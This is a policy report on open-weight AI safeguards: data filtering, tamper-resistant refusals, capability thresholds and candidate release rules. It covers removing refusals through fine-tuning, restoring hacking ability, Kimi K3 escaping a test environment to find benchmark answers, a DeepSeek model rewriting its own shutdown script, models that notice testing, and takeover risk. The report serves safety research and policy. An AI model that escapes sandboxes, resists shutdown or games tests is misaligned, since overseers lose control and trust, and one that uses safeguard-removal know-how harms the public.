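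This is probably not pretraining data filtering in the sense used so far. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", its predecessor from July. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber data from the "training corpus", which sounds broader, but Maier's more detailed account mentions only mid-training and reinforcement learning. If the two models share a pretrained base, K3.1 Pro started with everything K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

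Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard, which outsiders cannot check. Antipov (2026) describes the conditions in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. The tasks use real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an exploit that runs code of its choosing in an isolated environment. It must retrieve a hidden string to prove that the exploit worked. There is no strict limit on time or generated text.

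Constantin (2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open-weight model, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The new round of training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over K3 when it included the security data and by 47.7 points when it didn't, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

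That fraction somewhat understates the effect, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Suppose that every task is equally hard and that the three attempts are independent. If *P* is the share of tasks solved within three attempts, the chance of success on a single attempt is:

> *p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/3)

This gives about 13% for K3, 43% for the released K3.1 Pro and 54% for the version trained with the security data. By this measure, removing the security data prevented a little over a quarter of the increase. The figures are only illustrative because real tasks differ in difficulty, but most of the improvement remains either way.

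### Why the score fell so little

According to Antipov, Moonshot's explanation is that a model gets better at hacking as it gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions, even after the developer stops training it to hack. If this is right, a better data filter wouldn't help much, because the remaining ability comes from data the developer wants to keep.

The result has other possible explanations. The removal came late, so the further training may have built on a lot of security knowledge from K3's pretraining. The filter may also have missed relevant material, since ordinary code repositories are full of bug reports and security fixes. A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch on the same code, remove security material from one of them at every stage, and compare how well they write exploits and do ordinary debugging. Roland and colleagues'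 cybersecurity module, built from research papers, doesn't provide this comparison.

Separability also depends on how removing the security data affects useful work, and there is less evidence about that. Moonshot says it preserved the model's performance on ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The released model is therefore good at coding, but measuring how much the removal reduced its coding ability would require a score for the version trained with the security data.

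The case also provides little evidence about tampering. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the lost ability, and that Moonshot offered no independent evidence that its method is durable. An attacker would not need rare documents to restore it. Flawed programs are easy to find, and a computer can check automatically whether an exploit worked, so the skill is well suited to reinforcement learning. K3's weights are public, so a well-funded group could repeat the post-training with security tasks included.

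The Chinese security team MopMonk AI has shown that further training can substantially improve an open-weight model's hacking, although OpenAI's attempt with the older gpt-oss had achieved little. MopMonk trained DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on security work and released the result in November as a tool for defenders. 机器之心 reports that it passed 24.3% of the tasks on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, nearly 60% more than the original model. The original must therefore have passed about 15%, although it scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Exploit tests evidently differ so much that a rule would have to name the test as well as the passing score. MopMonk's result also doesn't show how much effort it would take to restore the abilities removed from K3.1 Pro, because the team was adding to a different model's existing ability.

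### What outside testers found

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of AISI's tests of the released K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. On a small company network with ordinary protections, including antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, where the model starts outside the network without a password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. A successful run cost around $42. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need to remove any refusal behavior.

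The third network had no known weaknesses, and neither model got through it in 12 attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models got through it in every run they completed. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so K3.1 Pro as released is probably well short of that level, though it could be above a lower threshold. The networks were easier than many real targets because they had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

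AISI did not test exploit writing, the skill Moonshot had tried to reduce, and had no version trained with the security data for comparison, so its results don't measure the effect of removing that data. They do show that even without the data, the model could attack a modestly protected network by itself.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it never promised to remove the ability altogether. It also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison fits this claim, as Mythos 5 had been out for about four and a half months. Moonshot argues that wide access helps defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review. But Moonshot's standard is relative, like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models, so a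 model can meet it and still be above a capability threshold.

K3 had seemed to offer some hope that hacking ability could lag behind general ability. It reached step 17 on average in a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, in a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published by the US standards agency NIST. But K3 scored close to those models on popular general tests, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

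This is weak evidence of separability, though. K3 was also far behind in mathematics, so the popular tests may have overstated its general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap, but this remains a hypothesis. The gap also didn't last. Three months later, after more post-training without the security data, K3.1 Pro had more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's exploit test.

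### Filtering toxic text

Developers also want to control behaviours that require no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. Filtering has worked less well for these behaviours than for biological knowledge.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) describes a filter for harmful web text, built using 600,000 safety-scored samples. Two classifiers scored the pretraining data, one based on a language model and the other on a smaller text-embedding model. The team used the higher of the two scores, so that one classifier could catch a document the other missed. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) trains models on varying amounts of toxic text, then tests several ways of making them less toxic. The models that had seen toxic text were more toxic at first, but their toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards. Too much toxic text seemed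 to reverse this advantage, so the best amount may be small but not zero.

O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* that both teams found filtered models with safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered models with the same training. O'Brien's team ran further attacks on the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and they could also be manipulated by prompts containing a few examples of harmful answers.

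Image generators have a related problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), some models trained only on images that a safety classifier had approved, yet 16.6% of their test outputs were unsafe. A much stricter filter, which kept an image only if four separate classifiers approved it, removed another 14.7% of the approved images but lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.6%. Mislabelled images could not explain the remaining unsafe outputs. A model may be able to combine harmless things it has learned, such as what bodies and weapons look like, into a harmful image.

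The same researchers fine-tuned all their models on attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe, and every model then produced unsafe outputs at a higher rate. They suggest that this training made the models better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones. People often fine-tune image models to make their images more realistic, so a safeguard based on filtering could weaken without anyone attacking it.

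### The knowledge and propensity hypothesis

Maini's and Li's teams speculated that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. A model that has never seen an insult, for example, may have trouble learning not to write one. O'Brien and colleagues noted that this doesn't fit their results, since their models resisted tampering better when they knew less about hazardous biology. They proposed that the explanation applies to a model's propensities but not to its knowledge.

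A model can learn a propensity, such as agreeing to harmful requests, from ordinary examples of people doing what someone asks, because the propensity requires no precise information. But if the training data lacks the few documents that contain a scientific fact, the model can't reconstruct their contents just by becoming more willing to help.

O'Brien and colleagues call this speculation, and most of the evidence for it is still indirect. Their biology results fit the part about knowledge, as do those of another project they cite, which trained models of up to 500 million parameters on filtered data. The toxicity studies fit the part about propensities. But these experiments use different models, filters, attacks and measures of success, since the biology exams test whether a model can answer questions and the toxicity tests look at what it writes. A stronger test would start with one training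 set, filter a field of knowledge out of one copy and a propensity out of another, and apply equally strong attacks to the resulting models.

The difference might also come from how widely the material is spread. Hazardous biology appears in relatively few documents, while toxic text is common across the internet, so a filter for toxic text probably misses more. Rathi and Radford's results count somewhat against this explanation, since token removal worked well even though medical words were common in their web data. Knowledge may therefore be removable even when widespread, if the filter is precise enough.

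The hypothesis also explains less about durability than it seems to. Viral sequences are precise and made up a small part of the protein models' training data, but a little further training on those sequences restored the lost ability.

Skills such as writing exploits don't fit neatly into either category. They require real ability, so they aren't just propensities, but a model can acquire much of that ability by practising on harmless tasks. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering is a weak safeguard against such skills, although its late start makes the evidence less direct.

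### Thresholds with no text to remove

Developers have also set thresholds for AI research and loss of control, and neither has a body of hazardous text that a filter could target.

AI research draws on programming, statistics, experimental design and judgement about which results to pursue. A developer could remove machine learning papers and code for training models from the training data, but the model would still have the underlying skills and could read the papers later. Removing them would also make the model less useful to the many companies that want help with machine learning.

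Moonshot AI gives an example of ordinary engineering that is close to AI research. K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human on an anatomical model with 402 muscle components. Over 167 assignments, it trained a controller, analysed the results, diagnosed what had gone wrong and tried again. The simulated person fell over within seconds at first, but could walk for 11.2 seconds by the end. When changing the training reward failed to improve the arm movements, K3.1 Pro ran tests on the simulator instead. This work is harmless and might help someone design artificial limbs, but it uses much the same skills as research on AI.

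Loss of control would require both the ability to get around restrictions and a propensity to act in ways that people could not stop. Constantin mentions that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Nobody was hurt, and the episode was far from a catastrophe. But the escape required only some technical skill and a strong tendency to finish the task, and developers deliberately train both into agents.

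A developer could filter out some of the relevant knowledge, such as descriptions of how companies monitor their AI systems, so that a model would know less about how to avoid detection. The hypothesis predicts that filtering could work on precise facts like these, but it gives much less reason to expect that filtering would remove the tendency to evade control. A model with a web browser could also find the descriptions online, and one that is good at hacking might not need them.

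If a model crosses either threshold, its developer can't meet a domain-specific requirement by removing one subject from what the model knows. The developer would need tamper-resistant training that suppresses a broad skill or tendency without ruining the model, and the methods tested so far don't come close to this. Otherwise, the developer would have to release a generally weaker model or keep the weights closed.

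The table compares the hazards. The last column concerns training after release, whether deliberate or accidental.

| Hazard | Reduction from removing data | Cost to the nearest useful ability | Does it survive fine-tuning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, in text models | Large on exam questions | Minor for general biology; no evidence for vaccine research | Partly, after 10,000 steps |
| Viruses, in protein models | Large in the biggest model | Almost none for other proteins | No, recovery cost under $80 |
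| Chemical weapons | Modest, measured only together with other weapons | No significant loss in ordinary science | No evidence |
| Nuclear physics | Clear in text prediction by small models | Little, by the same measure | Only against a small attack |
| Writing software exploits | Small, from 90.5% to 81.0% | No evidence | No evidence |
| Toxic text and harmful compliance | Less toxic at first, but sometimes easier to manipulate | No evidence | No consistent benefit |
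| Unsafe images | Partial, with 13.6% still unsafe under the strictest filter | No systematic loss of image quality | No, even safe images weaken it |
| AI research ability | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Loss of control | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

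## Arguments for each scope and rules in between

For most hazards, nobody knows how well a safeguard would withstand tampering, so the choice of rule depends partly on what to do until that is known. Public arguments about open weights mostly concern whether to release a model at all, rather than which of its safeguards must survive tampering. This section names the source of each argument that someone has already made. The other arguments are reconstructions from the evidence in earlier sections.

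### Proportion to the measured hazard

A domain-specific rule requires protection only where tests have found danger, so a rise in a model's biology score adds no requirements for its fraud refusals. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rates its models separately in each domain for a related reason: a model that trails the leaders on average could still pose the greatest risk in one field.

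However, a threshold covers only part of what determines harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats a threshold as a sensible trigger for stricter controls, but not as enough to settle a release decision. Two equally capable models may need different treatment if attackers have good substitutes for only one of them, or if defenders can make wider use of one. Refusing to help with fraud also prevents more harm when a developer's new model can keep up a convincing deception for weeks than when its previous model wrote clumsy scam emails. A supporter of the narrow rule could accept this and reply that regulators should then test models for fraud capability and set a threshold for it, instead of relying on a virology score.

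Another argument for the narrow rule is that some techniques for meeting it partly work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, ranks data filtering among the most durable defences available. Outside biology, the prospects are less clear. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open weights, describes research on whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. In August it offered grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists as an open question whether fine-tuning can improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones.

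The narrow rule may achieve little even if developers can meet it. Restoring the removed biology knowledge has cost under $100 in small models, and a filtered model can still use that knowledge when given documents that contain it. If testers supply those documents, the most capable models may fail the narrow rule as well as the broad one, and either rule would then block their release. The narrow rule's feasibility advantage is probably greatest for models slightly over a threshold.

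### Research on models that people can change

Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run open models on their own infrastructure during an incident, and that local groups can adapt them to languages that companies neglect.

A whole-model safeguard would hinder some safety research. Researchers train away a model's refusals to find out what it can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a safeguard that resists everyone with budget *B* would also resist researchers with that budget.

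One reply is that developers could give vetted researchers an unprotected copy. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting credentialed researchers download the model, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or work with it in a sandbox without access to its raw weights. This would preserve much of the research, though companies that choose who gets access may exclude their harshest critics.

It is also unclear how much safety research needs the largest open models. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant had looked for safety work using the full weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and found little, because researchers mostly used versions with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If that is still true, a rule that stopped only the largest releases would hinder safety research less than its opponents suggest. Another participant expected researchers to use bigger models as the tools for handling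 them improved.

### Do dangerous abilities rise together?

One argument for a whole-model rule is that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make frontier models valuable seem to be the same ones that make them dangerous, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Kimi K3.1 Pro got much better at hacking even after Moonshot removed the security data from its later training. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A model that crosses one threshold is therefore probably closer to the others than its predecessor was, and removing its safeguards would probably increase its dangerous capability more.

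But a developer can measure how close a model is to a second threshold. If the model has crossed it, the domain-specific rule already covers that domain. If it hasn't, the correlation between domains is a stronger reason to test every domain carefully than to make every refusal tamper-resistant.

The harder problem is that a developer tests a model once, while its weights stay in circulation for years. Attack methods and tools keep improving, and budget *B* buys more computing each year. MopMonk, for example, improved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's hacking ability after the model's release. The model in the worked example scored 44 in cybersecurity under the strongest attack, against a threshold of 60. If better tools and training added 10 points a year, its score would reach the threshold after about 19 months, and the developer could not recall the model.

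The whole-model rule doesn't fully solve this either. A company that trains the model to find bugs in its own software can make it better at hacking without overcoming any refusals. Tamper-resistant refusals might still stop someone from using the improved model for an attack, but only if the request looked like an attack. To limit the ability itself, a rule would need to require that the model's capabilities at release be some margin below each threshold.

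### Harms that no domain test covers

A domain-specific rule offers no protection against harms it doesn't list, however serious they are. Some serious harms have no capability threshold. For example, people already use modified open-weight image models to make sexual images of children, and capability scores in biology or hacking don't measure that risk. Developers also differ in which harms they list. DeepSeek tracks harmful manipulation, such as large-scale deception, while OpenAI and Meta leave it off the lists described earlier.

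Opponents can argue that someone who wants help with petty fraud can use last year's open model, whose refusals can be removed in minutes, so hardening the new model's refusals prevents only the harm that the older one could not do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. The argument is weaker when the new model is much better at the harmful task. It also gives no reason to tolerate sexual images of children, for which a rule could forbid the relevant training data in every model without waiting for a model to reach any threshold.

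Another argument for breadth is that a harmful project may draw on several fields. A person trying to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as knowledge, and a supplier may refuse to sell the materials. A model that lacks virology knowledge might still help the person deceive that supplier. Such help matters because much of the protection against biological weapons lies outside AI. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND has proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including disrupting access to the materials.

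A well-written domain-specific rule can cover most of this. If *c_d* measures how much a model helps with the whole project, including getting materials, then help with deception raises the biology score. A virology exam would not measure that help. The argument therefore supports testing whole projects, but it gives no reason to extend the rule to petty fraud that has no link to weapons.

### A requirement that works as a ban

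The most serious objection to the whole-model rule is that no developer can currently meet it if it sets a substantial budget *B*. All 21 models in *TamperBench* gave harmful answers after tampering, including those with published defences. For now, requiring durable refusals in every domain therefore in effect bans publishing any model that would cross a threshold without its protections.

A supporter could welcome a rule that amounts to a ban, because a ban is easy to check, would end if someone found a better technique, and would give companies a reason to look for one. But the rule should then be debated as a ban, including the loss of every benefit of the models it stops. Requirements like this push technology forward when a solution is fairly close, and tests so far show little sign of one. The rule could also discourage partial progress. A developer that built an excellent biology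 safeguard would still fail if its model's fraud refusals could be removed, so it might skip the biology work and only offer the model as a hosted service.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a different objection, that restricting distribution does not fix the underlying weakness. Fine-tuning removed safeguards from the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from the open-weight Llama-2, and many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a company that hosts a model can still inspect the training data and shut down a customised copy. However, Casper and colleagues consider detecting disguised harmful data an unsolved problem.

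A ban in one country might also just change which models people download. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority or leave the field to China. This argument supports building safer open models but doesn't directly favour either scope. It also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish whatever they build, which DeepSeek's new policy makes less certain.

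### Greenblatt's estimate of the stakes

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, around 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation. He was comparing this with a world where nobody published such models and closed ones had good safeguards. He made the estimate soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's weapons threshold.

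Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt used Covid, which he said killed around 30 million people, as his model and guessed that open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points means 30,000 expected deaths a year, and an increase of about 0.33 points means 100,000. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One reader thought 0.1 points was too low. Another doubted that many terrorists try to kill as many people as possible, since they rarely use the simpler methods already available. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens in August 2026 that most dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed.

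At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. He still concluded that release at this level would probably do more good than harm, because he was more worried about AI systems taking control from people. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could help reduce the takeover risk by letting outside researchers fine-tune models freely and study their internal activity, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

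A short calculation, not Greenblatt's own, shows why the second consideration can outweigh the first. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would have to reduce that figure by one part in 16,000. An effect that small is plausible but hard to measure, and open release could just as easily increase expected deaths. Greenblatt noted that open weights may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thought was probably bad. He also said that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access.

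He did not campaign for release. He described it as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain benefit, and said that a company publishing such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He expected open release to become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times faster, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so his conclusion may not apply to the newest ones.

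For the question of scope, let *D* be the expected harm from biology, *f* the share of it that a biology safeguard prevents, *H* the harm from everything else and *V* the value of openness. A whole-model rule that blocks the release then does better than a domain-specific rule that allows it if:

> (1 − *f*) × *D* + *H* > *V*

All 100,000 deaths in Greenblatt's estimate belong to *D*. Someone who accepts this estimate has a strong reason to want a high *f*, and much less reason to care whether fraud refusals survive fine-tuning. Greenblatt himself wanted companies that publish such models to at least filter out virology data and campaign for better screening of DNA orders, which is much closer to the domain-specific approach. Someone who thinks *f* will stay near zero, and who gives takeover risk little weight, should prefer the ban.

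The figure also covers a whole class of models rather than a single release. If several such models are already public, releasing another adds few deaths. But Tse and colleagues warn that such small increases add up, as OpenAI's gpt-oss team did before them.

### Evidence that any rule would need

Several rules fall between the two extremes. Under any of them, a developer seeking approval could submit the same basic file, which follows from the definitions earlier in this report:

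1. A description of the attacker, written before testing. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Together they would turn *B* from a sum of money into a realistic group of people.
2. The results of attacks in the crossed domain. Testers would train the model to comply, teach it the missing material, and give it a browser and relevant documents, separately and in combination. They would report every attempt, including the best.
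3. Checks in the other domains, using the same compliant version of the model. These would include a check that hardening one safeguard had not weakened another, as happened with TAR.
4. An adaptability test. The developer would fine-tune the model and its unprotected twin on the same ordinary tasks, at least one of them close to the removed subject, and report each gap *g_t*.

Few developers have published even the second item. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of published pre-release fine-tuning attacks for only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss. They add that researchers have mostly tested fine-tuning and neglected other changes, such as merging two models or pruning weights.

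A reviewer can check some of this directly. Tse and colleagues recommend audits with full access to the weights, which asks little of a developer who is about to publish them. The twin, the training data and the developer's in-house attack data are more sensitive, but without them a reviewer can't confirm what a filter removed or whether the twin differs only in its safeguards. Comparing developers is also difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that methods, baselines and reporting formats all vary.

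No reviewer can verify that the testers found the strongest attack. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but not safe. If testers try 30 attacks chosen at random from those an attacker might use, and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

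### The crossed domain and its neighbours

One intermediate rule would require tamper resistance in the domain where the model crossed the threshold and in any field that contributes heavily to that domain. For biology, those fields might include chemistry and the use of protein-design software. This rule addresses the argument about mixed projects without requiring developers to make fraud refusals tamper-resistant.

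The main difficulty is drawing the boundary. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies on specialised design tools and one by RAND on general language models. Both organisations concluded that current systems still needed a skilled user, but RAND considered the issue much more urgent. So even within biology, experts who look at different tools can disagree about where the danger lies.

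A regulator could determine by experiment which neighbouring fields the requirement should cover. Testers would give the model whole projects in the crossed domain, suppress its ability in one neighbouring field at a time, and measure how far its score fell. The requirement would then cover any field whose suppression lowered the score enough. GRAM's removable modules would make this test fairly easy, but a developer that filters its training data might need another training run for each field.

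The developer would add attacks in each neighbouring field, and tasks that combine several fields, to the basic file. The adaptability test would have to cover chemists as well as vaccine researchers, because each added field removes knowledge that is useful to someone. A reviewer could not verify that the list of fields was complete, since a field might seem irrelevant only because nobody had thought of a project that uses it.

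### Every tracked domain, with a margin

A second rule would apply to all the domains a developer tracks once the model crosses any threshold, but would leave ordinary refusals alone. Without a margin, it adds nothing to the domain-specific rule. A domain counts as uncrossed only if the strongest attack within *B* leaves even the unprotected twin below the threshold. The rule therefore needs a margin *m_d* for what may happen after release:

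> For every tracked domain *d*, the maximum of *c_d*(*a*(*M*)) over all *a* in *A*(*B*) is at most *τ_d* − *m_d*.

If tools and training add 10 points a year, protection for one year requires a 10-point margin, which lowers the ceiling from 60 to 50. The example model would pass in cybersecurity (44) and AI research (31) but fail in biology (52). A three-year margin would lower the ceiling to 30, and the model would fail in all three domains.

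DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is the nearest existing example. It rates a model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of these domains, the highest of three tiers, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

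The middle tier covers models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but remain below the frontier. According to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), DeepSeek must favour mitigations for these models that still work after release, test the models without external guardrails, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026). Removing the ability is the domain-specific remedy within this broader rule.

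The lowest tier is more permissive because a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can be released under standard procedures, even if that existing model is already dangerous. Testing without external guardrails means switching off the filters on DeepSeek's servers, which is a much weaker test than training the model not to refuse. Removing the filters can still change the results a lot. When Concordia AI evaluated a DeepSeek model in November, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and in 40% without them.

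Under this rule, the developer would submit the results of full attacks in every tracked domain and explain how it chose each margin. Loss of control would be the hardest domain to document, because testers would have to look for the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and anyone can train a new tendency into a published model. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence, while DeepSeek includes it in its policy.

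The size of the margin is also hard to verify because it depends on a forecast of future tools. 程 calls quantifying the margin an open problem for the whole industry. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses, and its own staff make up the committee that approves releases, so outsiders would have to trust the company's judgement.

### Removal plus a limit on retrieved help

Another rule would keep the narrow scope but close its largest gap. The developer would have to remove the hazardous domain, then show that the model stays below the threshold when an attacker gives it the missing documents.

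The main evidence would come from the trial suggested earlier, which compares people who have only search tools with people who also have either the filtered model or an unfiltered version of it. Everyone would work on the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous project, with the same library of removed documents. The testers would first train both models to comply. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct comparison of this kind with large models on complex tasks. They suspect that a model with knowledge of a field is better at searching it, as human experts are. If so, filtering would protect somewhat more than the open-book exam suggested.

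Such trials are slow and expensive, and those with groups of 8 to 10 people, like Anthropic's earlier trial, would detect only large differences. Developers could run many more trials with AI agents instead of people, but these would not show what a novice can do in a laboratory.

A reviewer could not check the result against documents that an attacker might have but testers lack, or against search tools that don't exist yet. Policy outside the model can help a little. Guerra suggests tiered access to the biological datasets most open to misuse, so that legitimate scientists can use them but others can't easily download them. If that worked, the library in the test could be smaller. But a model might then pass because of a restriction its developer doesn't control, and fail in practice once somebody leaked the data.

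### Staged release

Staged release changes when people get the weights and can be combined with any of the other rules. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a recent example. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered broader access and an online service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

A hosted fine-tuning service with few restrictions on data would be a particularly useful stage. Casper and colleagues point out that users would have little reason to disguise harmful training data, so the developer could see more realistic misuse before deciding whether to publish the weights. Other intermediate options are less mature. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part, and sending data back and forth slows the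 model down. Encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

At each stage, the developer would submit usage records, reports of misuse and the results of new attacks, which would be judged against conditions the developer had set beforehand. The developer would repeat the tests if it changed the model between stages. The delay gives defenders time to use the model before attackers can modify it.

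A reviewer could confirm that nothing went wrong during the early stages, but not that nothing would go wrong later. Vetted partners don't represent future attackers, and a cautious attacker could wait for the weights. Reviewers would also see only the kinds of fine-tuning the service offers, so merging, pruning and direct changes to activations would first appear on private machines after the final stage.
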